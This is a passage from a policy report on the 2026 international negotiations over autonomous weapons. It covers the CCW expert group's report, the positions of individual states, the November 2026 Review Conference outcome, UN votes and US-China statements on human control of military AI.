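Austria's delegate said the level of ambition remained "quite below our expectations", although the common ground was "no minor feat". Human Rights Watch described the report as "significantly watered down" but sufficient to launch negotiations. The ICRC's delegate called it a missed opportunity because it mostly restates general rules instead of giving specific guidance to people who develop and use the weapons.

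In den Bosch compared the report with ten years in which the group had agreed on little more than principles, while his critics compared it with drafts that most delegations had been willing to accept. The critics' judgement seems right if the report is meant to guide an officer planning a patrol. The officer would learn from it that control and human judgement are necessary, but not how long the weapon may search or whether it may alter its own target list. The report is more impressive as a diplomatic result, because Russia, the United States and China accepted the same text as Austria and Brazil.

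### What states want next

At the preparatory meeting in September, the main question was whether to start negotiating. By then, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including 70 parties to the convention, or about 55% of all parties. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 parties in favour. Brazil spoke for 47 states in a joint statement coordinated with Norway and Ireland, and Algeria made a similar appeal on behalf of the African parties.

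These states mostly want two tiers of rules, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the rest. Not all of them insist on a treaty for everything. Norway would combine binding rules with practical guidelines, and Switzerland is open to mixing legal and political commitments. Norway also proposed bringing in specialists to resolve technical questions during the negotiations, as states did in the early 2000s when they drafted the protocol on explosive remnants of war. Supporters answer the objection that too much remains unsettled by saying that states should resolve the open questions in negotiations.

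The ICRC wants a new protocol that goes further than any of the drafts. In its working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) again proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting all others to military objectives by nature. It also wants to restore the ban on unpredictable weapons. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate argued that the group had finished its work and should not simply get the same mandate again.

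The United States prefers voluntary norms. Its delegate praised the new description of the weapons and the paragraphs on control and human judgement. The delegate also proposed a mandate of several years, more meeting days, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. Under the proposal, states would voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law. This plan could produce useful guidance, since the drafts leave many terms undefined, but it would postpone any binding rule for years while the weapons spread.

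Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". Türkiye did not want the elements used as a step towards a treaty. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate added that nothing in them should restrict legitimate research and industry or require states to share source code or training data. India raised a similar concern about research. It supported further deliberation, including on how states carry out the guiding principles at home, and opposed parallel negotiations elsewhere.

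China's position is less clear. In September its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and a mandate that everyone could accept. China has long spoken of prohibiting some autonomous weapons, but the class it described in 2018 was narrow. It covered lethal weapons that nobody can stop once they start, that act without human intervention throughout, that kill indiscriminately, and that learn in ways exceeding human expectations. Such a ban would not cover a munition with a working off switch, even if it recognised targets badly.

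Singapore's delegate made the most practical case against hurrying, arguing that a treaty, though supposed to be the gold standard, would hardly be effective if the states that develop and operate these weapons stayed out. The mine ban treaty supports this worry. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving it, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Yet the treaty also led many countries to destroy their stocks and made mines harder to buy and to defend politically. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could have similar effects, but it would restrict supply less because components such as cameras and software have so many civilian uses.

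Panama's delegate pointed to Article 8 of the convention as another way forward. It allows a majority of the parties, if they number at least 18, to have a conference convened on a new protocol. In September, 70 parties supported negotiations, more than the 65 needed. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol by consensus, as states did with the convention itself, so a single state could still block it.

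### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, ending a day later than planned. Midway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of supporting states at 98, up from 76. The legal news service Jurist describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating an instrument, so the rise may partly reflect a looser definition of support.

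Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. Their opposition and that of other military powers prevented the conference from authorising treaty negotiations.

Instead, it gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will not decide whether this will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the group has finished drafting. Ziegler (2026) sums up the outcome in the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots criticised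 the new mandate as diluted.

The new mandate goes beyond the old one by requiring the group to write an instrument. From 2024 to 2026, the group formulated elements that might go into one. The mandate is more than the discussion forum Russia had asked for in September, and it gives the United States the multi-year process it wanted.

Leaving the legal form until last may help with the drafting, because a state can discuss a limit on search time without committing itself to a treaty. It may also lead to weaker wording, because a government that fears the text could become binding has reason to weaken each clause in advance, as happened with "shall". Even if the group agrees on a text, any one party can prevent it from becoming a protocol. Supporters of a treaty could then have given up strong wording to win over states that never intended to be bound by it.

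### Votes in New York and talks in Shenzhen

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can veto its resolutions. It adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and by 166 to 3 in December 2024. In 2025, 156 states voted for a third resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, but the United States joined Russia in voting against it. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports that this resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

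The resulting UN General Assembly resolution, 80/57, recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances. It also reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with IHL. A government that sees humanitarian benefits in autonomy could support both statements, which partly explains the large majorities. A vote for the resolution therefore does not necessarily mean support for a treaty.

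The Assembly could open its own treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. At the preparatory meeting, South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the subject to another forum, and South Korea feared that competing processes would undermine each other. Their caution is understandable while the CCW is still producing agreed texts, but it will be harder to maintain if the group reaches the end of 2028 with nothing to adopt.

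The United States and China have also discussed military AI directly. At a summit in September 2026, they agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

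US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The two governments had been more explicit in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

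Even if Bessent's account is accurate, "involved" is vague. An officer who chooses a search area and launches a munition is involved in the attack, so the agreement might not exclude any weapon that either army has. If the agreement required a person to approve each target, it would rule out weapons that American policy permits, and the Pentagon would presumably have had to announce a policy change. A promise between the two countries could still be valuable if they wrote it down and agreed on which decisions it covers.

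### What binds states today

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons as a class. The 2026 elements, the guiding principles and the General Assembly's resolutions are not legally binding. Neither is a 2023 political declaration on military AI that the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed.

The general law of war still binds states, through Additional Protocol I for its parties and the core customary rules for all others. A few older treaties, such as the CCW's rules on land mines and the 1907 convention on sea mines, cover particular devices that count as autonomous weapons on a broad definition, but they bind only their parties.

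Lawyers may still cite the 2026 elements as evidence of how states understand existing law. When every party to the CCW lets a text pass that says compliance requires control and human judgement, any party will find it awkward to argue later that IHL has nothing to do with human control. Türkiye's delegate tried to limit this effect by saying that the references to control set no standard beyond existing law. Other governments can make the same argument, and no court has yet ruled on how much human control existing law requires over an autonomous weapon.
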